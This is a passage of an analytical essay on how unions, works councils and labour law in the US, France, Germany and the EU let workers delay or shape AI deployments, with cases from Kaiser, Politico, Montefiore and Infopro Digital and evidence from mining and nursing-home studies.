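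The managers' main concern was speed. They argued that AI was developing so fast, and competition in health care was so strong, that Kaiser needed to evaluate, buy and install new tools more quickly. Delay, they said, could harm patients, frustrate clinicians and put Kaiser behind its rivals. Union representatives replied that leaving workers out caused delay. They described tools that Kaiser had bought or installed before workers could comment, and others where nobody had used workers' comments. They believed that involving workers early would help find design faults before they became expensive, and that workers would accept AI more readily if union leaders they trusted could vouch for it.

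The managers agreed that moving too fast could mean costly rework, but neither side gave figures. For example, if involving nurses from the start adds eight weeks to a project, and a tool that doesn't fit their work needs 26 weeks of redesign, early involvement saves time on average when it cuts the chance of a redesign by more than 31 percentage points. That is a large cut, though the calculation leaves out the harm a badly designed tool does while people use it. Duke's Sepsis Watch is mixed evidence for early involvement, since clinicians shaped it from the beginning but it took three years and still needed changes after launch.

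The unions lost some other arguments. They asked for a list of the AI tools that Kaiser already used, and managers replied that compiling one might not be feasible. They suggested joining Kaiser's existing technology committees, and managers objected that those committees handled confidential and financial matters. The two sides also disagreed over the word "override". Managers said the law already required licensed staff such as nurses to make their own decisions, and the unions asked what would protect the judgement of the many workers without a licence. The agreement addresses this concern with the phrase about the ability to intervene, which appears in a preamble that Kochan and colleagues say "does not establish clear, enforceable guidelines or guardrails".

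A pay dispute then delayed the AI agreement. The Alliance's unions struck for five days in October 2025, and the largest group of nurses among them struck for four weeks early the next year. In February 2026 Kaiser stopped negotiating nationally and dealt with each local union separately. In March the two sides attached the AI text to each local contract. In July, 11 months after negotiators had approved the text, a report by Kochan and colleagues still described the launch of the task force as a future step, and Kaiser could keep buying AI in the meantime.

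### The advice nurses

The best-known complaints about AI at Kaiser came from nurses outside this agreement. *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (The Markup, July 2026) reported the experiences of seven current and former nurses who give patients advice by phone. They belong to the California Nurses Association, which has its own contract with Kaiser and was about to negotiate a new one for 25,000 nurses, 1,000 of them in call centres.

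The nurses said that managers criticised them for calls longer than 15 minutes, and that software tried to predict each day whether they were being unproductive. For several months in 2024, Kaiser also tested an AI tool that rated the empathy and tone of their voices. One nurse said it did not understand the job and "would grade us wrong all the time". Another said she feared a low score, so she stopped herself from comforting a woman who had just been diagnosed with terminal cancer. Kaiser said that it does not use average call length to assess staff and that people review the results of its monitoring tools. It declined to discuss the tone-rating tool.

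These nurses' contract also requires Kaiser to tell the union about new technology, but the union says Kaiser does not always do so. It therefore asks members to report any new system they see, and uses the reports to organise resistance. Nurses signed a petition against the tone-rating tool, and Kaiser ended the test in November 2024, though managers told union representatives that it might return. The union also says it stopped a pilot in which cameras would have replaced the staff who sit with confused patients.

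By the union's account, its members achieved more by finding AI tools and protesting than by waiting for notice. The Coalition, the other group of partnership unions at Kaiser, runs a similar campaign under the slogan "see something, say something". A notice clause depends on the employer knowing what it has deployed. Kaiser's managers told the Alliance that a full list of AI tools might not be feasible, and Kaiser declined to give The Markup a list.

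The nurses could not say whether the pressure had harmed anyone, because their contact with patients ends with the call. A request for state records in 2024 found no patient complaints about the length of Kaiser's calls. That is weak reassurance, since patients have no way to know when a nurse has left out advice.

### Politico's 21 months

In August 2024 Politico published live AI summaries of the Democratic National Convention without warning its journalists' union, the PEN Guild. The Guild filed its first grievance, a formal complaint under the contract, the same month. Politico published AI summaries again during the vice-presidential debate on 1 October. The dispute later also covered Capitol AI Report-Builder, a tool that wrote policy reports for paying subscribers.

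An arbitrator ruled on 26 November 2025 that Politico had broken its union contract by using both tools without notice, bargaining or human oversight. According to NewsGuild, he found that the summaries had appeared unedited at the top of Politico's homepage, and that nobody had corrected their factual errors. The reports cited journalists' articles but misinterpreted them and contained "glaring errors". He concluded that AI "as used in these instances" could not yet match human work for accuracy and reliability.

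That conclusion comes from comparing unedited AI text with journalism that editors had checked. The comparison doesn't show much about how the same tools would have done with the editing the contract required. But it is good evidence that practitioners can spot this kind of fault. A reporter who opened a summary of her own article could see at once that it was wrong, much as the Thai nurses could see that a rejected photograph was readable.

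Politico's leaders said they respected the decision. They also told staff that the media business was changing and that "we must adapt quickly" (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'*). After the two sides spent months negotiating a remedy, Politico agreed in May 2026 to shut down the Report-Builder and never revive the live summaries (NewsGuild, *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*).

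Politico's journalists had a right to 60 days' notice before the company introduced an AI tool, but they didn't get a shutdown until 21 months after they first complained. It took about 15 months to reach a ruling and another six to agree on a remedy. Politico set the pace of deployment during that time.

Suppose the hospital with 20 wards likewise replaced its sepsis checklist with the software everywhere, without the notice its contract requires. On the earlier figures, it would miss 300 cases a year instead of 200. If the nurses needed 21 months to get the checklist back, the hospital would miss about 175 extra cases in that time. A 60-day wait by itself would have prevented only about 16 of these misses. The notice period matters mainly because it lets nurses bargain before the harm occurs, and preventing the remaining misses would have depended on what they achieved in those talks.

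Slow enforcement also gives employers a reason to ignore the clause. An employer that complies waits at least two months and may have to change the tool or give it up. One that goes ahead can use the tool until it loses the dispute. If the only penalty is having to switch the tool off, the employer is no worse off than if it had complied, apart from legal fees, annoyed staff and any bad publicity. Politico's journalists brought their employer a good deal of bad publicity. These consequences may deter a newspaper, but a company with a more profitable tool might accept them.

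Delay also weakens the evidence. The arbitrator judged tools that Politico had introduced when language models were much less capable, and a new version might have made fewer mistakes by the time the two sides agreed on a remedy. Politico can presumably still propose a new tool if it gives notice and bargains this time.

Contracts could deal with most of this by barring the employer from using a disputed tool until talks or arbitration end, and by giving the arbitrator a deadline. Without the deadline, a union could hold back a sound tool for 15 months by filing a grievance, which would turn a right to delay into something close to a veto. If arbitration were limited to 60 days, for example, a mistaken grievance would delay a good tool by about two months at most.

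### What counts as AI?

A clause on AI also has to specify what counts as AI, which was the central question in a dispute at Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx. Nurses there ratified a contract in February 2026 after a strike. It included safeguards against AI, according to AJMC (2026), a journal about managed health care. On 28 May, the hospital told 12 nurses in writing that it would eliminate their jobs in 45 days.

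The 12 worked in utilisation review, where they read patients' records and made the case to insurers that treatment was medically necessary and should be paid for. After the strike, Montefiore gave them Datavant software that speeds up sending records to insurers. Marilyn Shuler, one of the nurses, said they had thought it was there to clear the backlog from the strike, but when the workload returned to normal, managers told them to keep using it, according to Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them*. The software became permanent without anything like an approval step.

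The union said Montefiore was replacing nurses with AI and breaking the new contract. In NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), Shuler asked the hospital to stop the layoffs, keep a licensed nurse on the final review and use AI to support the nurses. Montefiore called the union's account "inaccurate and misleading", according to the Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI*. A spokesperson described the software as a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process". Ajita Mathew, another nurse, said managers had told staff that Datavant was not AI. Truthdig reports that Datavant describes itself as an AI platform on its website.

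The website doesn't settle whether the software is AI, because a company that sells AI can sell ordinary software too. Littler, a law firm that advises employers, says emerging legal definitions of AI depend on "inference". Under the European Union's definition, an AI system infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. If a clerk picks the relevant pages of a patient's record and the software sends them to the insurer, the software infers nothing. If the software picks the pages itself because they seem likely to persuade the insurer, it is probably AI. Mathew said managers had told the nurses that "someone" would click on the pages needed, but that it wasn't clear whether this would be a nurse or a machine.

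Only the hospital and the vendor knew the answer, and the nurses needed it to show that the clause applied. They also had little time, because the layoffs took effect on 12 July, as TechSpot reported, 45 days after the letters. Politico's journalists waited 15 months for a ruling. An arbitrator may order an employer to take people back, but by then some will have retired or found other work.

A clause can avoid the problem by referring to what a technology does to the work, regardless of how the technology works. Kaiser's agreement uses both approaches. Its notice duty covers only "new AI technology" for monitoring, but its introduction also commits Kaiser to tell staff in good time about new technology that affects their roles and workflows. That wording would cover Datavant's software however it was described, as well as a tool like Duke's Sepsis Watch, which its team never described to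 staff as AI. The drawback of the wider wording is that a large hospital changes its software constantly, and if every update required notice, the union would soon stop reading the notices. Limiting the duty to changes that remove a human check or a job would cover most of what matters.

### Jobs and safety

Employers can object that unions want clauses like these to protect jobs, and cite safety because it sounds more respectable. Unions' own statements give this objection a lot of support. In one speech, Laura Nilsson, president of the Munson nurses' union, said that technology should not replace nurses' judgement and also that "We don't want it to take jobs". At Politico, the duty to give notice depends on changes in job duties and the risk of layoffs. Under that wording, an accurate tool that led to ten layoffs would require notice, but an unreliable tool that changed nobody's job might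 not.

Nurses also have a financial reason to find fault with AI, whether or not it is safe. Mills Rodrigo reports that an AI nurse from Hippocratic AI costs $9 an hour, while registered nurses earn roughly $40. As the earlier ward calculation showed, a pilot is much less worthwhile if its staff often reject sound tools.

National Nurses United argues that staffing is a safety issue, and cites research linking fewer patients per nurse to fewer deaths. It would rather hospitals hire more nurses than buy technology to make up for a shortage. This is a good argument for staffing ratios, but a hospital could keep its ratios and still add a sepsis alert. Allegheny General's agreement seems to allow this, since it is meant to protect the ratios and, as the union describes it, does not keep AI out.

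Nurses disagree about the technology. Pat Kane, NYSNA's executive director, complained that some members were repeating their bosses' claim that automation and virtual nursing could relieve overwork. Those members may be wrong, but they do the same work as the members who oppose the technology. A contract clause gives power to the union, so nurses who favor the technology can influence decisions under the clause only if the union's own procedures allow it.

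Amos Laor, the lawyer for the union at Politico, said that journalists' reputations and their ability to do their jobs depend on accuracy, so ethical standards in the newsroom are part of their rights as workers. This is a reason to expect journalists and readers to have the same interests when a tool publishes errors next to journalists' names, but not when an accurate tool makes journalists redundant.

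The best reply is that some jobs also serve as checks on errors. James Walker, a nurse on Munson's bargaining committee, gave the example of a blood-pressure cuff that isn't on properly. If the reading goes straight into the record, software may recommend the wrong treatment, while a nurse in the room could see that the cuff is loose. A clause that slows layoffs protects useful and useless checks equally. It also slows deployment, even if it never mentions safety, because the pace of deployment includes how fast human checks disappear.

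At Montefiore, nobody outside the hospital could tell which kind the 12 nurses were. The union said that complicated cases would go wrong without them and that patients might never get approval for an operation. The hospital said that the software handled paperwork. Neither gave figures on how often insurers refused to pay before and after the software arrived. If insurers refused 10 percent of the nurses' cases and 12 percent of the software's, the formula given earlier implies that comparing about 3,800 cases under each system would probably reveal the difference. Twelve nurses handling 15 cases a day each would get through that many in about a month. A clause requiring such a comparison before any layoff would have answered the safety question without anyone having to judge the union's motives.

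Kaiser's talks suggest another way to separate the two issues. Kaiser already had an agreement that protects workers from layoffs when technology changes. Job security came up only briefly in the AI negotiations, which Kochan and colleagues attribute partly to that protection. Union representatives may also have kept quiet about jobs to seem open to AI. Still, people who were less afraid for their jobs spent most of 150 hours on patients' trust, the quality of the work and who should be consulted when. Staff with that protection would have less reason to reject a sound tool, and managers would have less excuse to dismiss valid objections.

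## Where does the law let employees delay an AI system?

The nurses at Montefiore could rely on their contract's AI clause only if they could show that Datavant's software was AI. French employees can often delay an AI system without such a clause, because the Labour Code requires employers to consult the works council about new technology. German works councils have a stronger right over a narrower range of tools. American employees have very little say unless they have a union.

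### The French rule

A French company with at least 50 employees must consult its works council before it introduces a new technology. The council's opinion is only advisory, but the company may not put the project into effect during the consultation, according to *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026), a note by the law firm Flichy Grangé. This rule is part of the Labour Code, which applies to private hospitals. Public hospitals have staff committees under separate rules.

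The employer first gives the council written information about the project. The council then has one month to give its opinion, two if it appoints an expert, or three if an expert is involved and the consultation takes place in both the company's central council and its local ones. A company agreement can set different time limits. The employer pays 80 percent of the expert's fee. If the council gives no opinion in time, the law counts its silence as a negative opinion. The employer must give reasons for its response to the council's proposals, and can then go ahead.

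A council that gets too little information can ask a judge to order the missing documents. The request does not pause the consultation period, but the judge can set a new period that starts when the employer hands the documents over. If the employer skips the consultation or starts the project before it ends, the council can ask for an urgent order suspending the project, with a penalty for each day the employer disobeys. French judges have ruled on these requests faster than the arbitrator in the Politico dispute, who took 15 months. In the CS Group case described below, the judge ruled ten weeks after the council sued.

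The Labour Code sets the same time limits whether an employer plans to keep its human checks or remove them. Based on the earlier sepsis figures, a two-month wait would lead to about 23 more missed cases if the hospital planned to keep its checklist, but would prevent about 17 if it planned to scrap it.

### Pilots, upgrades and tools already in use

French judges have ruled on AI and consultation several times since early 2025.

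| Ruling | What the employer introduced | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanterre, February 2025 | Several AI applications in a "test phase" | Suspended | Staff were already using them |
| Créteil, July 2025 | Generative AI at a trade-press group | Suspended | New technology likely to affect journalists' work |
| Paris, September 2025 | A new version of a staff chatbot | No consultation needed | No new functions that affected staff |
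| Paris, September 2025 | A platform for generative AI | Suspended | First introduction, offered to all staff |
| Nanterre, January 2026 | Two staffing programs | Suspended | Use by all staff and in annual reviews |
| Paris, February 2026 | A trial of Microsoft's Copilot 365 | No consultation needed | Short, voluntary, and no clear effect on work |
| Paris Court of Appeal, May 2026 | AI tools in a newsroom | Suspended | New to the company and likely to change tasks |

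An employer cannot always avoid consultation by calling the first stage a pilot. In the first Nanterre case, the company told its council about the AI applications in January 2024 but refused to consult it. The council sued in June, and the company opened a consultation in September. In November the council went back to court because staff were using the tools before it had given its opinion. The company replied that it was still testing, but the court held that this was a first deployment and no longer a simple experiment, according to *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA* by CMS, a law firm that advises employers.

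The Copilot trial in Paris, by contrast, did not require consultation, because it was due to last four months, only volunteers took part, and the company had not decided whether to deploy the tool afterwards. CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important* adds that a council could still claim a consultation if such a trial dragged on until the decision to deploy was effectively made. A pilot can therefore go ahead without consultation if it is short, optional and reversible, and a silent trial fits these conditions well. A one-ward pilot that replaces the sepsis checklist would probably not qualify, because every nurse on the ward would have to work differently.

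It is less clear that consulting the council before a pilot is better for safety. Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), an employment law journal, raises the question of whether to consult it on the experiment itself or at the end, when the employer has the results and makes its final choice. Before the pilot, the council can influence which wards take part and what counts as failure, but it has no local evidence. If it is consulted once that evidence exists, the hospital may already have paid for the system in 20 wards.

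French law partly solves this by requiring a consultation before each decision when a project involves several. The judge restated that principle in the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025), the ruling on the public broadcaster France Télévisions' chatbot and platform. The principle would give employees a say at every separately decided stage of a deployment, but it also gives employers a reason to have fewer stages. If a hospital extended its tool in five separately decided stages and the council appointed an expert each time, the consultations alone could take ten months, compared with two months for a single plan covering all 20 wards.

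Upgrades are harder for a council to delay. France Télévisions had consulted its council in 2022 about Raiponse, a chatbot that answers employees' questions about matters such as their rights and leave. The new version ran on a large language model and could write, summarise and translate. Council members worried that wrong answers might lead employees to give up their rights. The judge noted that the old version had been right only about 85 percent of the time, so the danger was not new, and that the council had not shown that the new version would affect employees. Under this reasoning, a vendor could upgrade a sepsis tool without any consultation, even if the new version missed more patients.

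In the same case, the judge suspended MedIAGen, a platform that gave staff secure access to generative AI and let them build their own assistants. About 800 people had used it for a year or so, and the company planned to offer it to everyone. France Télévisions said it had created the platform because many employees were already connecting to outside AI services from their work computers. The suspension therefore stopped the spread of an approved tool designed to replace those services, which remained easy to reach. The judge thought the company's final decision would still benefit from the council's opinion.

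Grégoire Loiseau, a law professor who works with CMS, criticised this part of the ruling in CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*. He argued that the judge had ordered a consultation on the mere suspicion of a risk, although 800 people's experience over several months should have revealed any real effects. He added that a late consultation makes sense only if the company can still change its plans. His first objection puts much of the burden of evidence on the council, which often lacks the data. An employer who had never looked for problems could then cite the lack of findings as a reason not to consult.

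Employees who have already started using AI on their own don't lose the right to a collective say. In the case before the Paris Court of Appeal, a specialist media company had set rules for using ChatGPT and added an editorial assistant to its intranet to transcribe recordings, correct text and suggest headlines. Some employees had been using AI tools on their own initiative. Flichy Grangé reports that the court interpreted "new technology" broadly to mean technology new to that company, even if it was common elsewhere.

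### Working conditions or safety?

The courts decided these cases mainly on how the system would affect employees' work. The clearest example is CS Group, a French software company with 2,241 employees. It wanted to replace Whoz, a program in which employees listed their skills and generated CVs, with two others, Napta and Cornerstone Skills. The judge accepted that Whoz already used AI and that the new programs did little more, according to Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026). But only two business units had used Whoz, while all employees would use the new programs. Managers would also use the data in annual reviews and to assign people to projects, so CS Group had to consult the council. CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA* concludes that a tool's effects now matter more than its technical novelty.

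The council in the Copilot case had called Copilot an important change to health, safety or working conditions, and warned that jobs might disappear and work might intensify. The judge considered these dangers hypothetical and found that higher productivity does not by itself put employees' health at risk. CMS doubts that the council would have won by calling Copilot a new technology instead, because the judge found no definite effect on anyone's work.

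Even when a safety argument succeeds, it concerns the safety of employees. French law, like Politico's notice clause, gives employees little help against an unreliable tool that harms only patients and leaves their own work unchanged. But if the tool's errors create extra work, employees can complain about their working conditions, as nurses can when they must chase false alarms.

The penalties are modest. The judge ordered CS Group to open a consultation and to suspend the programs in the meantime. Disobeying either order would cost 500 euros a day for up to 90 days, starting a month after the company received the ruling, so the most it could owe is 90,000 euros, or about 40 euros per employee. CS Group had already stopped the rollout voluntarily while it waited for the decision. At France Télévisions, the penalty was 1,500 euros a day for up to six months. A company determined to deploy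 a valuable AI system could afford such sums, although it would also risk prosecution for obstructing the council and a new order with higher penalties.

### What the delay achieved at Infopro Digital

The Créteil case involved Gisi and Groupe Moniteur, two Infopro Digital subsidiaries that publish trade magazines such as L'Usine nouvelle. According to *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative*, a statement by staff representatives circulated by the journalists' union SNJ, the company had to switch off its generative AI tools until the consultation ended or pay 1,000 euros a day. CMS's *L'IA suspendue* notes that the judge let the company's working groups on AI continue.

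According to SNJ-CGT's *Déploiement des outils d'intelligence artificielle générative (IAg) à Infopro Digital* (2025), managers waited until the end of August 2025, six weeks after the ruling, and then switched off only ChatGPT and a tool called Digi. An expert studied the project for two months and concluded that employees were poorly informed and untrained. Both councils gave unfavourable opinions. The company refused to write a charter on AI or to hold regular consultations as the project developed. It promised only a training plan, and both tools were back by 9 December.

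This account comes from the staff representatives, who had good reason to stress how little the company conceded. It is still relevant to the safety argument's third claim, that a power to delay changes the outcome. The employees won a pause of just over three months and used it to gather evidence, but they could not make the company act on most of what they found.

In May 2026 Infopro announced that it would cut the jobs of all 19 of its permanent copy editors and have five new editors work with AI on its 26 titles. The staff representatives said in SNJ-CGT's *Infopro Digital* (2026) that managers had cited tests they called very conclusive but could not produce a single magazine that had been checked without human intervention.

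Gisi's council went back to court in July. It argued that the company had never simulated real use of the tool or analysed each title separately, and that people would have to check the AI's work, as the company admitted. The council's expert predicted excessive workloads and lower-quality work. In September the Créteil court suspended the reorganisation and eight redundancies at Gisi (Boursorama, *L'Usine nouvelle, LSA*, 2026). The judge ordered the company to test the tool in real conditions and produce trial issues, to establish which of the copy editors' tasks the tool could do (Paquette, *LSA, l’Usine Nouvelle… la justice retoque le remplacement des journalistes par l’IA*, 2026). If it disobeyed, the company would have to pay 8,000 euros a day for three months, or about 720,000 euros in all.

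Of these rulings, this one comes closest to what supporters of practitioner control want. The company may not remove a human check until it has tested the replacement on real work. The council won by showing a risk to the copy editors' health, but the tests will also show whether readers would get worse magazines. It helped that the council had an expert's report and that the plan named the jobs that would go, so the judge did not have to guess at the effects as in the Copilot case.

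Unions now use consultation requirements to gain leverage in wider disputes. On 30 September 2026, a managers' union at RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport, raised a formal alert that the company had not consulted its elected representatives on AI. Under RATP's procedure, the company must meet the union and record the outcome within five working days. ActuIA's *IA à la RATP* (2026) notes that elections for staff representatives were due to start on 19 October. The complaint may be justified, but the upcoming elections gave the union another reason to make it.

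### Germany: a shared decision

Section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act requires employers to get the works council's agreement before they introduce or use technical devices "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long interpreted this to include any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If an employer goes ahead without agreement, the council can ask a labour court to stop the employer.

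A sepsis tool that recorded when each nurse opened an alert would almost certainly qualify, because a manager could use the record to find the slowest nurse. A tool that kept no record of who used it might not qualify, even if it were less accurate. Public employers have separate rules, as in France, and so do church-run hospitals.

If the two sides can't agree, either can take the dispute to a conciliation board. Each side names the same number of members, and the two sides choose an impartial chair together. If they can't agree on a chair, a labour court appoints one. The members first vote without the chair. If they tie, they discuss the dispute again and vote with the chair. The board's decision takes the place of an agreement, so neither side has an absolute veto. For example, the board might allow the sepsis tool on condition that the hospital deletes the names of the nurses who opened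 each alert. Unlike French consultation, the process has no fixed time limit.

The board has to weigh the interests of the business and of the employees concerned. The Act does not mention patients or customers, though a hospital could hardly deny that patient safety is one of its own interests. The board may therefore set good rules for what managers can do with the data without addressing how many patients the tool misses.

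In 2021 Germany made it easier for works councils to get expert advice on AI. A council normally has to show that it needs an outside expert before the employer must pay for one. Under section 80 of the Works Constitution Act, it no longer has to show this when it must assess the introduction or use of AI, though the two sides still have to agree on the expert and the cost. Section 90 also requires employers to inform the council in good time when they plan to use AI in work processes, and to discuss the consequences for employees with it, even if the tool can't monitor anyone.

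The works council's right to consent depends on monitoring, so it does not cover every use of AI. In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court refused a works council's request to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT in a web browser through private accounts. This was partly because the employer could not see what employees did in those accounts. An employer who would need the council's consent to buy a company licence with usage records may therefore not need it if they tell staff to sign up privately instead.

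### The EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act also requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a "high-risk" AI system at work (article 26). The category covers software for recruitment, promotion and dismissal, for assigning tasks based on people's behaviour or traits, and for monitoring performance. The Act lets member states keep or introduce laws that protect workers better, so the French and German rules still apply.

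The duty to inform staff does not slow deployment by itself, since an employer could tell them the day before. It also covers only workers who are "subject to" the system. Nurses who receive sepsis alerts use the tool, but its subjects are the patients, so the hospital might not have to tell the nurses anything under this article. Other parts of the Act may matter more for safety. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed poses a serious enough risk. The employer decides whether to suspend the system, though it could appoint nurses as overseers.

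The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, the date given in a guide for works councils by Solidaires, a French group of trade unions. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and staff monitoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices. JSS's *La réglementation va-t-elle bloquer le recrutement par IA ?* (2026) therefore described the Act in late August as only partly in force.

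### The United States: bargaining, if there is a union

In the United States, an employer without a union can introduce almost any AI system whenever it likes, and only about one worker in ten belongs to a union. Where employees have one, the National Labor Relations Act requires private employers to bargain in good faith over wages, hours and other conditions of employment. The Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Katz* (1962) that an employer may not change these on its own during negotiations, but it may put its final offer into effect if the two sides reach a genuine deadlock. The law sets no minimum period, so the delay depends on how long the two sides still have something to discuss.

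The main dispute is about which decisions employers must bargain over. In *Fibreboard* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer had to bargain before replacing its maintenance workers with a contractor's employees who did the same work. In a separate opinion, Justice Stewart wrote that employers need not bargain over decisions "at the core of entrepreneurial control", and gave investment in labour-saving machinery as an example. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), a cleaning company had ended a contract with a nursing home and dismissed the staff there. The Court held that the company did not have to bargain over that decision, but did have to bargain over its effects, such as severance pay, early enough for the talks to be meaningful.

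An AI system can fall on either side of this line. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, ruled in 1997 that Colgate-Palmolive had to bargain over hidden workplace cameras, and software that scores nurses' phone calls looks similar. A hospital would have a stronger case for buying a sepsis tool without bargaining, because it could call the purchase a decision about how to treat patients. It would still have to discuss the effects on nurses' workload and discipline. Many contracts also contain a management-rights clause, in which the union gives up some of its right to bargain, and the Board has changed its mind more than once about how explicit such a clause must be.

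American law makes it difficult to set up something like a works council without a union. The National Labor Relations Act prohibits employers from dominating or supporting an employee organisation that deals with them over working conditions. In *Electromation* (1992), the National Labor Relations Board applied this rule against committees that an employer had created to discuss matters such as pay and absence. A hospital that set up a nurses' committee to negotiate over AI might break the same rule. Delegating the decision is safer. In *Crown Cork & Seal* (2001), the Board approved committees at a can factory that made management decisions themselves, including stopping the production line, instead of putting proposals to managers. So a non-union hospital could more easily let ward staff decide when a sepsis tool reaches the next ward than bargain with them about it.

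### Do these rights slow adoption?

*Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (Genz, Bellmann and Matthes, 2019) combines a large survey of workplaces with records on their employees. Workplaces with a works council had less digital technology than otherwise similar workplaces without one. The pattern reversed where many employees had physically demanding jobs, and councils there seemed to encourage digital technology, perhaps because it spared people heavy work.

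A wider comparison points the other way. Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023), in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, studied more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries and found that those with employee representatives were more likely to use robots and data analytics. Both studies have difficulty isolating the effect of representation, because employees may organise in companies that are already changing fast, and well-run companies may be more willing both to invest and to work with representatives. Most of the technology they measured also predates generative AI.

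There is cleaner evidence on a different power, worker seats on company boards. In 1994 Germany stopped requiring newly incorporated stock corporations to give employees a third of their supervisory board seats, but slightly older corporations had to keep them. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared the two groups and found that companies with worker directors had, if anything, invested more. This makes it less likely that giving workers formal power generally deters investment, but directors with a third of the votes can be outvoted, and they do not decide when a tool reaches a particular ward.

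These studies measure how much technology a workplace has, not how long it took to arrive or how well it worked. Their results would barely change if a council delayed every system by two months and then accepted it, and would not change at all if a council persuaded an employer to replace a bad tool with a better one, although patients would benefit most from that use of the delay.

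## Are workplaces safer when workers can stop the work?

American coal companies must report injuries and deaths to the government, and hospitals record which patients die, so researchers can compare workplaces where workers have more power with those where they have less. Nobody has yet made such comparisons for AI. Most existing ones measure the effect of having a union. They help test whether workers' power changes outcomes, but unions do much besides stopping work, and they rarely decide how fast a new system spreads.

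### Coal mines

Some of the best evidence comes from underground coal mines. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, studied 2,635 American mines between 1993 and 2010, while the share with a union fell from 18 to 9 percent. After allowing for differences such as size, age, productivity and past safety record, she estimated that union mines had 14 to 32 percent fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures, burns and amputations, and 29 to 83 percent fewer deaths than similar mines without a union. The range for deaths is wide because deaths are rare. Union mines had 75 in those 18 years.

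The authority to stop work may be part of the reason. The main miners' union, the United Mine Workers of America, has safety committees at its mines, and its contract with a group of coal operators lets them shut down hazardous sections in extreme cases. But the committees also inspect the mines themselves, accompany government inspectors and train miners, and Morantz's estimates combine the effects of all these activities. Among the largest quarter of mines, union mines had about 30 percent fewer traumatic injuries than nonunion mines, but among the smaller half they had no fewer. She suggests that unions in small mines may struggle to run active committees. If so, a right to stop work achieves little in mines where nobody has time to use it.

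Union mines also reported 35 percent more of the injuries that are harder to verify, such as repetitive strain. Morantz thinks reporting habits explain much of the difference, since miners without a union may fear reprisals and some union miners may claim too readily. If a hospital gave some wards power over an AI tool, those wards would probably report more faults too, and a manager who compared the counts might wrongly conclude that the tool worked worse there.

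Earlier studies had found no safety benefit from mining unions. One study of 213 mines in 1978 even found more injuries, including serious ones, at union mines. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, found fewer deaths at union mines in 1978–80, but the difference disappeared after it adjusted for mine size. In Morantz's data, the gap in traumatic injuries before 1999 was small enough to be due to chance. Unions may have become better at improving safety, or something else about union mines may have changed.

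Morantz had no figures on miners' age, experience or pay at each mine, and any of these might explain part of the gap. Most research suggests that dangerous mines are more likely to unionise, which would hide some of a union's benefit. Tracking mines that gained or lost a union would have been a cleaner test, but there were only 166 of them, and more than half also went through an upheaval such as a new owner or a collapse in output.

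### Hospitals and nursing homes

Miners who close a dangerous section protect themselves, but a nurse who objects to an AI tool mostly protects patients, so studies of patients are closer to the question. *Nurse Unions and Patient Outcomes* (Dube, Kaplan and Thompson, 2016) compared Californian hospitals where a union won an election between 1996 and 2005 with hospitals where it lost. The unionised hospitals did better on 12 of 13 patient outcomes that nursing might affect, but all 13 come from the same hospitals, so this is weaker evidence than 13 separate tests would be.

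Hospitals that held union elections had often been getting worse beforehand, and some would have recovered anyway. Comparing hospitals where the union won with those where it lost guards against this, because both groups had often been declining. The largest improvements came in the year of unionisation, before most new unions would have had time to negotiate a contract, so a contractual right to stop work is an unlikely explanation. Managers may have started listening to nurses, or nurses may have become more willing to speak up.

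*Impacts of Unionization on Quality and Productivity* (Sojourner, Frandsen and colleagues, 2015) had a stronger design and a less striking result. It compares nursing homes where a union narrowly won with homes where it narrowly lost. Such close results are largely luck, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Unionisation reduced staffing, and the quality of care did not decline. That suggests higher productivity, but not the improvement in care seen in California. The findings apply mainly to unions that barely won, which may have less influence than unions with solid support.

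The pandemic provided a test in nursing homes, where staff and residents faced the same danger. Adam Dean of George Washington University and three colleagues studied more than 13,000 American homes, starting in June 2020. According to Quartz's *Covid death rates were 11 percent lower in unionized US nursing homes*, the death rate from COVID-19 among residents was 10.8 percent lower in homes with a union, and staff were 6.8 percent less likely to catch the virus. Dean's team calculated that unions in every home could have prevented as many as 8,000 residents' deaths. That estimate assumes that unions caused the whole difference.

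Dean's earlier study of 355 homes in New York State, from the spring of 2020, found 30 percent fewer COVID-19 deaths in homes with a union (GW Today's *Unionized Nursing Homes Saw Fewer COVID-19 Deaths* (2020)). Masks were scarce at the time, and George Washington University's *Unionized Nursing Homes Had Fewer COVID-19 Deaths, New Study Finds* reports that homes with a union were 13.8 percent more likely to have N95 masks, which filter out most airborne particles. So the unions may have saved residents by demanding equipment, without stopping any work.

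Other differences between the homes could explain part of the result. Union homes had more hours from registered nurses per resident but fewer from less qualified staff, and they were most common in the Northeast, according to Skilled Nursing News' *Industry-Wide Unionization Could Have Led to 8,000 Fewer Nursing Home Resident Deaths* (2022). The Northeast had its worst outbreaks before June 2020, so many of its frailest residents had already died and many survivors had some immunity. An analysis that did not fully allow for this would overstate the unions' effect. The data on which homes had unions came from SEIU, a union that represents many of these workers. According to SEIU's *New study shows union difference in nursing homes*, the estimates were sometimes smaller and less precise when the researchers varied their method.

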